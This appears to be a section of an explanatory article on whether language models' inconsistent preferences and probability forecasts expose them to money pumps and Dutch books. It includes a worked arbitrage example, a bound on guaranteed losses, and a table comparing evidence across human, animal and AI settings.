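A trader who wants to run a money pump on a language model needs a stable preference cycle. The largest models rarely produce cycles, at least among very different outcomes. However, their inconsistencies are not all random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested several models and rejected, for every model and dataset, the hypothesis that a single ranking plus random noise explains their choices.

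Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) made the most direct attempt to answer this question. According to Andrews, they found that traders can exploit language models' cyclic preferences with money pumps and the models' inconsistent probabilities with Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose it money whatever happens. There appears to be no published case of a deployed AI agent losing its owner's money to a money pump.

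Researchers have measured Dutch books in more detail. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return the next day would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave these answers:

- 40.00% that the return would fall in one range;
- 38.33% that it would fall in the range next to it;
- 81.67% that it would fall in one or the other.

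The first two add up to only 78.33%. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if its forecast comes true, and the model will buy or sell tickets at prices equal to these probabilities. A trader can buy the first two tickets for 78.33 cents in total and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the return is, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents.

Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee against each model, per dollar of total bets. It ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding an irrelevant note to the question, such as one saying the user's phone battery was at 70%, could greatly increase GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency. Asking the model all 14 questions at once almost eliminated the inconsistency.

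These profits are hypothetical, because nobody traded with the models. An agent's actual loss would also depend on how much it was willing to bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as either present or absent, because a trader can increase any certain profit by raising the stakes. A spending limit may therefore protect an agent's owner more reliably than making the agent slightly more consistent.

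A limit on what the agent can owe still leaves room for losses. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a predictor whose probabilities now differ from what it should expect them to be, on average, after it learns something new. If $D$ is the largest such difference for any event, a trader can take at most this share of its wealth for certain:

$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

If an agent puts the chance of an event at 50% today but should expect its estimate to average 60% tomorrow, $D$ is 0.1 and the trader can take about 9%.

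Less consistent models also made less accurate forecasts. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. The economists' beliefs about prostate cancer did not show this pattern. This may be because the models probably differ far more in general capability than the economists do.

As with household wealth, the correlation does not show whether consistency itself helps, but researchers have tested this in forecasting. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, also found that more consistent models forecast better. They then built a forecaster that answered related questions and adjusted its answers until a trader could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. It became more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not on other rules, and its forecasts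 were no more accurate.

### The evidence by environment

| Environment | What happened to inconsistent agents | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A trader exploits people's reversals repeatedly | They lost money at first, and most then became consistent | Fairly strong: four experiments with broadly similar results |
| People trade in ordinary markets, with nobody exploiting them | Some became more consistent and others did not; the costs are mostly unknown | Mixed |
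| Households manage their money | They had less wealth | Strong for the correlation, weak for the cause |
| People choose between payments in an experiment | They earned more | Weak: one experiment |
| People decide whether to have a medical test | Their beliefs were no less accurate, and inconsistency did not seem to affect their decisions | Weak to moderate: one survey, which could have missed a small effect |
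| An animal must balance hunger against danger | An apparent cycle gave it the best chance of survival | Strong as mathematics, but a fuller description removes the cycle |
| A buyer uses quick rules to weigh several aims | A rule that produced a cycle gave better choices than a simpler, consistent one | Weak: a worked example |
| AI agents trade in a simulated market | Unknown for preference cycles; accurate pricing did not guarantee higher earnings | Weak: few markets and small differences |
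| A trader bets against an AI model's forecasts | They were open to certain losses, and their forecasts were less accurate | Strong for the correlation, but the bets were hypothetical and correcting the inconsistency did not improve accuracy |
| A trader runs a money pump on an AI agent | Researchers could exploit models, but there is no known case of a loss at work | Weak |
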